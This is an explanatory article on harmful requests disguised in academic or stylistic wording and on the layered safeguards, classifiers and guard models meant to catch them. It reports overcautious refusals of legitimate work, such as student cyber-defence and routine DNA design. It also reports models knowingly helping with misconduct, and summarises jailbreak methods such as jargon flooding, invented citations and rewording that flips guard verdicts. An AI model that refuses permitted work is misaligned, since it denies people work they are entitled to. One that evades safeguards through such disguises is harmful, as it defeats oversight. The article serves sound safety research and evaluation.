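# Harmful requests disguised in jargon and academic language

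## How academic wording can hide a harmful request

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safeguards to try to stop the models from giving harmful help, such as planning an attack on a computer network or growing a dangerous pathogen. Safeguards include the model's own training and separate programs that monitor the conversation. Some people try to get past them with scholarly disguise, which is academic or technical wording that makes a harmful request look like legitimate research. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sophisticated actors hide their intent by "making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research pursuits".

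Real researchers routinely write in academic language, so a safeguard that blocks every request written that way will also block people with good reasons to ask.

### One question in two registers

A register is the style of language suited to a setting, such as casual talk or a journal article. Someone might ask a friend, "Why does my bread go stale faster when I keep it in the fridge?" A food scientist might write, "What mechanisms account for the accelerated retrogradation of starch in wheat bread under refrigerated storage?" In retrogradation, the starch in a baked loaf slowly turns crystalline again, which makes the crumb firm.

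One good answer would serve both people, but the two requests share almost no wording. The scientist's version turns the verb "go stale" into a noun, calls the fridge a storage condition, and leaves out the person with the bread. It also names starch, which gives away part of the answer, so the content doesn't match perfectly either. Rewrites are seldom perfectly neutral, which makes it harder to test a safeguard with matched versions of a request.

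Lippincott, Ó Séaghdha and Korhonen (2011), in *Exploring subdomain variation in biomedical language*, summarise work by Biber and Gray, who found two traits that set academic writing apart. Academic writers pack information into phrases where other writers would add a clause, so "facilities that have been developed to treat waste" becomes "facilities for waste treatment". They also use passive verbs, verbs turned into nouns, and strings of nouns to leave out what they consider non-essential, which often includes who is doing something and why. Those details matter little in a question about bread, but in a question about a toxin they are what a careful reader would most like to know, and honest scholars leave them out by convention.

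A request can sound scholarly without using any specialist words from its field, because some features of academic language are common to all disciplines. *Which Potential Linguistic Challenges do Pre-Service Teachers Identify*, a study of mathematics texts, distinguishes these shared features, such as "consequently", long sentences and the passive voice, from features that belong to one subject, such as the word "equilateral".

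### What the disguise is made of

Harmful requests disguised as scholarship commonly use dense vocabulary, invented or misused citations, and formal problem statements, often together. *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describes one example, the 2025 "information overload" study, which combined dense language with fake sources.

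Dense vocabulary takes the bread example further, with rarer words, longer noun phrases, and more qualifications per sentence. The request underneath may be short and simple, but a reader has to work to find it.

Citations make a request seem more authoritative. The writer may misrepresent a real study or invent one. Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, tested whether either tactic would lead models to write stereotyped replies. On a bias scale from 0 to 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0 with no scholarly support, 1.71 with misrepresented studies and 2.56 with invented ones. The order was reversed for the older GPT-4, which averaged 1.09 with misrepresented studies and 0.57 with invented ones. Both models are now old, and a stereotyped reply is very different from a dangerous laboratory procedure, so the figures are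 weak evidence about today's risk. They do suggest that checking whether a reference exists would be a partial fix at best, because it would miss real studies that the writer has misrepresented.

A formal problem statement turns what a person wants into a research task with an objective, variables and constraints. "How do I keep bread soft for a week?" becomes "Identify the storage temperature and humidity that minimise crumb firmness over seven days." The new version reads as a technical problem with a correct solution and no longer mentions the person who wants the answer.

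None of this shows bad intent. Experts use dense vocabulary because it is precise, and they state problems formally because they were taught to think that way. Even a false citation may be an honest memory error.

### How ciphers, code and chemical notation differ

Other disguises change the symbols a request is written in. A person can put the request into a cipher, write it as computer code, or replace the name of a substance with chemical notation. The meaning stays the same, but a reader has to translate it into ordinary language first.

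*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) covers ten open models and three ways of rewriting harmful requests: Arabic in an informal Latin spelling, Hindi in a Latin transliteration, and English with some letters swapped for other characters. Models could often recover a request's meaning when asked only for that. They were roughly twice as likely to refuse when they could recover it, but they still didn't refuse 82% of the requests they could read. Most of those replies were useless, though, and specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of items under any rewriting. The models were small, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and stronger models might well give more usable answers.

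Someone repairing a safeguard against ciphers can have a program decode each message first, so that an ordinary filter can check it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filters that can handle common encoding schemes, and it lists indirect phrasing as a separate way around text filters. Academic language leaves nothing to decode, because the filter has already processed the request in its original ordinary or specialist words. Encoding and academic language can overlap, since a chemist's honest question may contain a formula, but a tester who mixes them in one experiment won't know which one got past the safeguard.

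### The layers a request meets

A pharmacology student might ask, in the style of a journal article, how a component of snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is harmless, but it is about a toxin.

The student's request may first go through an input classifier, a separate model that judges it before the main model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs such classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and toxicology is among the topics that can trigger them. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a paper the student attached could trigger a block even if the question would not. In a provider block like this, the provider's classifier stops a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have done. On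 the Fable models, the student would usually see a notice and get an answer from a less capable model.

If the question gets through, the main model may still decline it, because developers train models to decline some requests. This is called a model refusal. A refusal and a block may look much alike to the student, but they are faults in different programs, so the logs need to record which one occurred for the person repairing the system.

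The output classifier comes next and checks the answer, often together with the request. In practice, input and output checks are not always separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that scans the conversation and checks only whether the subject is sensitive. Anything it flags goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that works out which category of risk the answer falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Academic wording probably does little to hide the subject, since a dense question about a virus is still plainly about a virus. The reasoner has the harder task of judging the answer's risk.

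In the last layer, after the conversation, providers review accounts for patterns that no single message would show, such as repeated attempts to get working instructions. OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the account's restrictions, invite the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, or ban the account. This review can't stop an answer that has already been sent. OpenAI accepts some of that risk in biology because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

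Developers call this layering defence-in-depth. Its purpose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is to prevent harm "even if one layer fails". How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Two layers that each let through 10% of harmful requests will together let through only 1% if their failures are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same requests.

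Academic disguise is worrying because every layer of safeguards sees the same wording. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their failures will be less alike. That is sensible, but both may still miss the same request. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states its main finding in its title. If that finding holds generally, many monitors add less protection than their scores suggest.

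A test of one layer can't replace a test of the whole system. OpenAI says it runs its standard tests of resistance to adversarial prompts on the model alone, with the production classifiers turned off.

### Missed requests and wrongful blocks

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through (a missed request) or by stopping a legitimate one (a wrongful block).

Both errors are most likely in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge has legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Another example is captopril, which scientists arrived at by isolating parts of a venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner might need some of the same facts and might ask for them in nearly the same words. Any rule that separates requests by their text will therefore misjudge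 some people, and academic wording adds to the problem by making harmful requests sound more like those of experts.

The simplest response is to block more requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin." The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

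A similar trade-off appears in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two generations of OpenAI's models on requests that a safeguard should refuse and on benign ones. The results in OpenAI's system card, converted into the two errors, are as follows.

| Model, with safeguards | Missed requests | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier) | 33.8% | 1.0% |
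| GPT-6 Astra (later) | 17.1% | 4.7% |

Missed requests fell by half, and wrongful blocks rose nearly fivefold. SecureBio counted both evasive answers and outright blocks as refusals. It had noted that the answers that got through with the earlier model varied a good deal in risk, so a "missed request" in this table isn't always a serious failure.

The two columns are also percentages of groups of very different sizes. If 100 out of 100,000 biology requests were harmful and the test rates carried over to them (they may not, since test requests are rarely typical), the later model would miss about 17 harmful requests, compared with 34 for the earlier one. It would also wrongly block about 4,700 legitimate requests, compared with about 1,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the 17 could do. In biology the harm might be very serious, which is why Anthropic launched Fable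 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

Moving the cut-off on an existing classifier reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A classifier that is better at telling legitimate requests from harmful ones can reduce both. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier, and the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for missed requests. The original classifier was also extremely broad, and most of the improvement was in everyday health and classroom questions. The new one still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, where real experts and disguised requests sound most alike.

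### Attack success rate

Most tests of safeguards report one number. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests whose answers a judge labels harmful:

attack success rate = harmful requests with an answer labelled harmful ÷ all harmful requests tested

If a tester sends 200 harmful requests and the judge labels 30 of the answers harmful, the rate is 15%. The judge may be a person but is often another language model.

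*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that success rates from different studies often measure different things, partly because the studies allow different numbers of tries. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once, whereas an earlier study had reported 31% on a single try. So if a study gives the scholarly version of a request many tries and the plain version only one, the scholarly version may succeed more often because of the extra tries rather than the wording.

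The judge makes mistakes too. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly labels harmful, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The rate that a tester should expect to see is

t × α + f × (1 − α)

and not α. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. That should worry anyone who studies academic wording. A scholarly request tends to draw a long technical answer, and a judge without the expertise to tell a working procedure from an impressive-sounding one may well err differently there than on a plain reply.

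The test requests need checking as well. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity from one widely used set and found that only one clearly broke the provider's rules.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* compares indirect and blunt versions of the same 647 requests. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B answered 52.6% of the indirect versions and 1.9% of the blunt ones. Graders judged each answer against the original request, not the softened wording, so the indirect versions weren't held to a softer standard. Indirect wording is not the same as academic wording, though, so the gap may not be the same for academic requests.

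Even measured perfectly, an attack success rate counts only the harmful requests a safeguard misses. A safeguard that refused everything would score zero, but it would be useless to the pharmacology student and to every working virologist. Verified access, which means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and work the provider has checked, can help some of them, but most people who write in an academic register will never apply for it. The goal is therefore to let fewer disguised requests through without simply blocking more experts, which requires measuring both kinds of error every time the safeguard changes.

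## What tests have found when the wording changes

Several research groups have reworded harmful requests that models usually refuse and counted how many the models then answer. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested 31 models this way. They started with AILuminate, a standard set of harmful requests from the industry group MLCommons, and rewrote the requests in five families of literary, theological and bureaucratic styles. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the direct requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones.

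Galisai and colleagues give two versions of the higher figure, 55.14% for the rewritten requests and 55.75% "overall". An overall average that included the direct requests would be lower than 55.14%, so one figure is probably mislabelled, but the difference is too small to matter. All five families raised the rate a great deal, to between 36.83% and 64.68%.

Providers differed even more. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.73% of the rewritten requests and MiniMax's to 29.24%. OpenAI and Qwen were both near 42%, and several providers were above 65%. The rate for Moonshot AI's only model in the test, Kimi K2.5, was 72.5 points higher on rewritten requests than on direct ones, while Anthropic's was about 14 points higher. Both companies' rates on direct requests work out to only 2% or 3%, so a test of direct requests alone would have found almost no difference between them.

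Models from the same provider can differ widely in how they handle rewritten requests. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 Mini gave unsafe answers to 22.5% of these requests, the larger GPT-5.4 to 30.2%, and the open model GPT-OSS 20B to 59.5%. Galisai and colleagues sent all requests through public interfaces, so a low rate could reflect the model's training, a provider block, or both.

Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. They were told to mark an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. That rule probably inflates the figure for rewritten requests more than the figure for direct ones, because a long essay in an odd style is more likely to leave a judge uncertain than a flat refusal is. The judging instructions printed in the paper also include only the answer, not the request, and all three judges were among the 31 models under test. Judges often overstate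 success as well, and studies cited in *Recoverable but Unused* found that the length allowed for an answer can shift the rate by up to 30 points. The 55% is therefore best read as a high estimate. Still, judging errors would have to be extremely common to produce a gap of 51 points.

The "unsafe" rate was highest for advice about elections, at 68.99%, and was 62.36% for defamation. It averaged 57.47% for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but ranged across models from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.7% for DeepSeek V3.2.

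None of the benchmark's five families imitates scientific writing, which is its main limitation for studying scholarly disguise. The rewrites also change the model's task, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of style from that of the new task. The same laboratory had earlier obtained harmful answers by writing requests as poems, but it isn't entirely clear why that worked, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025).

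The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and several of their developers have since released newer ones. A team that wants a current figure can run the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *AHB*, a page in the UK government's library of model tests, links to the code and lists the commands.

### Dense jargon

The idea that jargon in particular defeats safeguards comes in large part from *InfoFlood* (2025), in which Advait Yadav and colleagues tested an automated method of burying harmful requests in dense academic prose. The method succeeded up to three times as often as the earlier attacks they compared it with. The researchers also report that commonly used defences, including OpenAI's moderation filter, failed to counter it.

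The results of that comparison with earlier attacks aren't comparable to the 55% from the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, because the *InfoFlood* method revised a request repeatedly until it worked, whereas Galisai and colleagues allowed a single message. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Yadav and colleagues tested, so the old results are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

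The results also don't show that jargon was responsible. Citations were only one of several things the method changed at once, so their separate effect is unknown. The requests also became much longer, which might account for some of the effect by itself. In an example from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a request grew from 13 words to 194.

Press coverage was less careful about the cause. In the subheading of *Researchers Jailbreak AI by Flooding It With Bullshit Jargon*, 404 Media wrote that models miss the danger in a request "if you use enough big words". In the university's account, Yadav similarly asked whether a model would answer because it "doesn't really understand what the question means". That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a high success rate can't confirm it, since a model might understand the request and answer anyway.

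Haohan Wang, who helped develop the method, argues that people don't really ask chatbots for the bomb instructions that testers often use. Wang would rather see tests of requests about suicide or manipulating a partner. If that is right, a high success rate on a standard set of test requests may be a poor measure of the harm a safeguard lets through in practice.

### Citations and claims of authority

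Ge and colleagues used misrepresented and invented studies to draw stereotyped replies from models, and tried removing parts of the disguise one at a time. When they removed the studies' author names or venues (the journals and conferences where the studies appeared), GPT-4o's bias scores fell and more of its replies scored zero. The smaller GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

Ge and colleagues also simplified the academic prose to a level a schoolchild could follow. GPT-4o's scores rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the scholarly style had been raising them. The researchers suggest that scientific writing may be harder to understand and therefore less persuasive. The results were not entirely consistent, though. Rephrasing the whole prompt without changing its meaning cut GPT-4o's average score from 1.71 to 1.01 but slightly raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama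 3.1 405B.

The method failed on Claude and OpenAI's o1. The researchers measured biased and toxic text, not dangerous instructions. They also told the models openly what sort of reply they wanted and used the studies to justify the request, so they were testing persuasion more than disguise.

There is other evidence that models rely too much on citations. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, some with real citations, some with invented ones and some with none. Adding either kind of citation raised the models' factual error rate. The increase was largest for true claims with invented citations, at 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the venue made almost no difference, which doesn't fit well with GPT-4o's behaviour in the earlier test. An older study of attacks, *The Dark Side of Trust* (2024), reports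 that references to academic papers and code repositories influenced models more than references to blogs or news articles.

Making a factual error is different from giving harmful help. A model might get a solvent's boiling point wrong because of an invented reference and still refuse to explain how to hurt someone with the solvent.

A user can also claim authority directly by saying who they are. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, added the persona of an institutional researcher to harmful requests in English. The share that models answered at least in part rose by 2.9 percentage points, a small but real effect.

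*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Llama, Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the user claimed legal authority, while Qwen 3 almost never refused, whatever the user claimed. Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the user politely claimed to act for a legal institution than when the user openly tried to override the safeguards. A later version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), tried different phrasings on one sensitive topic and found the same pattern. So the models were probably reacting to the claim itself, and a lawyer using one of them might get more help by leaving it out.

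### Formal style and what it leaves out

Islam and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests of register. Bengali has distinct formal and casual varieties, and educated speakers use both. They wrote harmful requests in the formal Bengali of newspapers, the official Bengali of government reports and the casual mix of Bengali and English that young people use online, along with two English versions. They tested 18 models and separated fully harmful answers from those that gave only partial help.

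| Version of the request | Partly or fully harmful answers | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, researcher persona | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, official style | 55.7% | 14.0% |
| Bengali, casual | 45.8% | 7.7% |

In matched requests, newspaper-style Bengali drew at least partial harmful help 17 points more often than casual Bengali. Most of that gap came from partial help, such as naming a tactic without explaining how to carry it out. The gap for fully harmful answers was about 6 points, and both English versions drew more of these answers than any Bengali version. Formal Bengali therefore looks like the bigger weakness if partial help counts, but English is more worrying if only complete help does. Either cut-off could be reasonable, depending on how dangerous partial help would be.

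More formality didn't always mean more success. Models answered requests in the official style less often than those in the newspaper style, even though the official style is at least as formal and includes named agencies and legal citations. One of the researchers read 200 of the harmful or partly harmful answers to newspaper-style requests and found that 97% took the form of a news article. The models may have been responding to the invitation to write an article as much as to the formal language. The casual versions often presented the user as someone asking a friend for help or facing an emergency, so they differed from the formal versions in more than register.

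The benchmark has no harmless requests for comparison, so it can't show whether a safeguard that resisted newspaper style would also start refusing real journalists. Panda and Rai, who looked at style more narrowly, found that merely formal wording had only a weak effect.

Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. They tested eight models on 270 research scenarios, using an existing set of requests for help with misconduct such as fabricating data. Each scenario has four versions of the improper request, from very overt to very covert, and one legitimate request. The models refused 85% of the most overt versions, 33% of the most covert ones, and 2% of the legitimate requests.

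When the researchers asked the models separately whether the most covert requests involved misconduct, the models answered yes 91% of the time. So, at least for this kind of request, failure to recognize misconduct can't be the main reason they complied.

Meguimtsop and Acuna then had a model edit single features of the improper requests and kept 116 edited versions that passed their checks.

| Change to the request | Refusals before | Refusals after | Requests edited |
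|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the action is acceptable, instead of asking for it | 52% | 88% | 32 |
| State the facts that the user wants to hide | 49% | 65% | 32 |
| State the user's personal motive | 55% | 63% | 39 |
| Give better writing as the goal, instead of misleading people | 44% | 41% | 13 |

The largest change is the hardest to interpret, because a user who asks whether something is acceptable wants a judgement rather than the work itself. The 3-point fall in the last row is well within the margin of error for 13 requests. The other two effects are modest, and both came from telling the model more about what was going on.

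None of the edits concerned vocabulary, but they suggest that models refuse less often when a request leaves out its purpose and context, as academic writing often does. If that omission matters more than the jargon, a safeguard could also miss plain-English requests that leave out the same details, and tests that use only jargon wouldn't reveal this.

Models' refusals depend on how a request is worded, which is about as well established as anything in this field. The pattern holds across dozens of models, several kinds of harm and at least two languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses 370 harmful requests in five versions each. As its title indicates, a test with one standard wording per request will make a model look more consistent than it is.

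The claim that jargon alone causes the failures has much weaker support. The studies with the most dramatic results changed the task, the length or the citations along with the style. In studies that isolated academic style, such as Ge and colleagues', making the style plainer didn't reduce the effect. The failures show a problem with the safeguard whatever their cause, but the cause matters for the repair, because a filter trained to flag long words would hinder scientists and might barely affect anyone else.

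Refusals can drop without an equal rise in harm. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing a single word made small open models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the harmfulness of their answers, as scored by a model, rose by at most 0.04. Some of the requests that were no longer refused evidently got little help.

### A disguised request that several models refused

Disguising a harmful request doesn't always work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on biology tasks that require software tools. They wrote one task to conceal its harmful purpose, which was to get around a biosecurity check. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, and the older Claude Opus 4 refused it 90% of the time.

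Other models attempted the task, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never refused and scored 0.78 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. The models that refused were therefore declining work that a comparable model could do well.

Five of the models also appear in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which allows a rough comparison. The first two columns of figures show how often a model gave unsafe answers to rewritten requests, so lower is better. The last two show refusals of biology tasks.

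| Model | Unsafe answers, all rewritten requests (Galisai and colleagues) | Unsafe answers, weapons requests only (Galisai and colleagues) | Refusals, concealed-purpose task (Liu and colleagues) | Refusals, routine DNA-design task (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 24.4% | 100% | 28% |
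| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 1% | 1% |

Models that resisted one kind of disguise generally resisted the other, which is encouraging because it suggests that developers can reduce the problem and that some already have. But GPT-5.4 refused the concealed biology task every time and still gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the rewritten weapons requests. The judges marked doubtful answers unsafe, so the true share may be lower, but even so, resisting one disguise every time doesn't mean a model will resist another.

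The last column shows that the models that refused the concealed task every time also refused the routine one between 28% and 58% of the time. The routine task was to design DNA fragments for a standard laboratory technique, which biologists use all the time but which could also help someone assemble a dangerous sequence. The models may have recognized the concealed request as harmful, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret the result, but they may also have been prone to refusing DNA design requests in general. They did refuse the concealed task more often than the routine one, and they rarely or never refused a third task, writing instructions for a laboratory robot, so they weren't refusing all biology requests. Even so, a researcher who needs DNA fragments for ordinary work could be refused.

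Liu and colleagues set out to measure what models can do in biology and didn't include an openly worded version of the concealed task, so their results can't show whether or how much the disguise helped. They ran each task ten times per model with fixed wording, whereas a determined attacker could keep trying new wordings.

The 100% score also combines provider blocks with model refusals, so a developer who wanted to copy it would first have to find out whether it came from the model's training or from a separate classifier.

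## Why safeguards react to wording more than to purpose

A model can identify a bad request and still help with it, as Meguimtsop and Acuna found with covert requests for help with misconduct. *SciIntBench* (2026), a set of tests on research misconduct, found that models generally refused openly improper requests from users who seemed naive or misguided, but many refused less often when the user was deliberately taking a shortcut. A safeguard that responded to purpose would probably not be more lenient with users who take shortcuts deliberately.

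There are three main explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safety training uses mostly blunt, casual examples | Models fail most in registers that the training left out, and fail less once developers add harmful examples in those registers |
| Models defer to signs of authority | A title or citation gets more help even for a plainly worded request, and a more impressive one gets more still |
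| The text doesn't contain the purpose | Careful human readers can't recover it either, and better training on the same text stops helping at some point |

More than one of these explanations can be true, but the problems they describe need different fixes. More varied training examples would help with the first but not the third.

### Safety training that covers too few registers

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced the term "mismatched generalisation" in *Jailbroken* (2023) for a gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. A model first learns from a wide range of text, including textbooks, journals and code. Its developers then use a much smaller and narrower set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The model may therefore understand a kind of language without having learned to refuse harmful requests written in it.

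Suppose a developer wanted a kitchen assistant to decline questions about bread, and trained it only on examples like "Why is my loaf stale?" The assistant might still answer a question about starch retrogradation, a process that makes bread go stale. It learned to process technical language long before it was trained to decline bread questions, and none of the examples in that training used such language.

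Wei and colleagues demonstrated the gap with encoded text, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They didn't test academic prose, and both models are long out of date, so their paper is the source of the idea but not evidence about scholarly disguise. They also describe a related problem called competing objectives. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can make those aims conflict. That could explain why models help with misconduct they can identify.

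Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to register in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard test sets and removed wording unrelated to the harm, such as an instruction to give the answer as a list. In 32 of 36 models, attacks succeeded more often with the extra wording than without it. The size of the effect had no significant link to a model's size or release date, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

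The comparison has a weakness, though. Removing the extra wording can leave a bare phrase that doesn't ask for anything, and a model's response may be less harmful simply because the model has no task.

Xiao and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, phrased as requests for lists for some versions and for poems for others. Each version became more willing to answer harmful requests in the style it was trained on, and the effect grew with the share of training examples in that style. Adding safety examples preserved refusals better when they matched that style.

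A style can weaken refusals if it is common in the helpful training examples, and also if it is rare in the safety examples. Both may be true of academic wording. Developers train models on huge numbers of exam questions and research problems, where the right response is to answer, and probably on far fewer harmful requests that read like a journal article. Outsiders can't easily check this because the leading companies don't publish their full safety training data. Galisai and colleagues also blame "weak generalization" for the much higher rate of unsafe answers to rewritten requests in their benchmark, but the higher rate alone doesn't show what the training lacked.

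Safety training has also changed since 2023. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse harmful requests, but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a newer method that focuses on whether the answer is safe. Explanations of GPT-4's behavior may therefore apply less well to its successors.

### Shortcuts in separate classifiers

Classifiers that work alongside the main model, often called guard models, also learn from examples and can pick up shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the data behind several of them. In one dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful". A guard could do well on that data by learning to treat refusal language as a sign that an answer is safe, whatever else the answer contains. The guard WG-7B scored 37.72% on the study's measure of sensitivity to such language, compared with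 0.71% for control wording.

Formulaic training data makes this kind of shortcut easier to learn. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals opened with a stock phrase and then gave a reason.

Guards can also change their verdict when only the phrasing changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard that rated one refusal safe and another unsafe. On a scale where 1 is safe, it scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41.

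Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guard models on reworded answers. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe changed. The "unsafe" groups were probably small, since several of the percentages are round numbers such as 50 and 75. An answer also counted as changed if the verdict differed on just one of its many rewordings. A small language model both wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may not have.

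Not every safeguard is this sensitive to wording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check the actions of AI agents, which are models that use software tools, before the agents take them. They reworded the user's request in several English styles, including casual and wordy, polite ones, but left the agent's proposed action unchanged. For every general-purpose model they used as a guard, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a trivial change of spacing did.

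The wording probably mattered so little because these guards had a concrete action to judge. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even when the researchers withheld the request. However, none of the styles was academic, and a chatbot's input classifier can judge only the request and the conversation around it.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also translated the requests, and those results fit mismatched generalisation better. Among nine smaller guards, the share of changed verdicts, after subtracting the effect of spacing, rose from 1.5% for French to 4.4% for Amharic, which is much rarer in training data. But some guards missed more attacks, while others blocked more harmless actions.

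### Legitimate requests that sound like attacks

A harmful training example usually contains many harmless words, and a model that learns to refuse the whole example may start to treat those words as warning signs. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such wording a refusal trigger, and it can be as ordinary as "Can you help me".

Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that refused very little and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They then sent it versions of those requests with the harmful part removed. The model had refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before the training, and it refused all of them afterwards. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, the model still refused 71% of the harmless versions and 96% of the school maths problems in a standard test.

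When the researchers replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones that resembled the harmful examples, refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, although the model answered harmful requests somewhat more often. A milder form of the same mechanism could explain some wrongful blocks in released models.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) looked for such blocks in real use. They analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a student doing legitimate defensive work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall refusal rate of 12.2%.

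The researchers then looked for 11 "offensive" terms (words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload"). They also looked for statements of authorisation, such as a student saying that the work was for the competition.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
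| With an offensive term and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |
| With an offensive term but no statement of authorisation | 28.7% |

Students who said they had permission were refused nearly twice as often as those who didn't. The published percentages imply that the 50% figure, which looks even worse, comes from only about ten requests.

Refusals were also concentrated in some of the most useful kinds of work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing security gaps in a computer's settings, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests about analysing logs.

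Some of these differences may have other causes. The requests with and without offensive terms were not matched versions of the same request, although Campbell and colleagues call them "semantically equivalent". Students who used the word "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier things. The refusal rates are probably too high, because the software that counted refusals labelled 50% of a 200-answer sample as refusals, whereas human readers labelled 35%. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse such work.

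### What predicted the refusals

Campbell and colleagues also tested which features of a request best predicted a refusal. One predictor used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Another predictor used only the offensive terms and the statements of authorisation.

They compared the predictors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The embeddings had an AUC of 0.827, while the offensive terms and authorisation together reached only 0.572.

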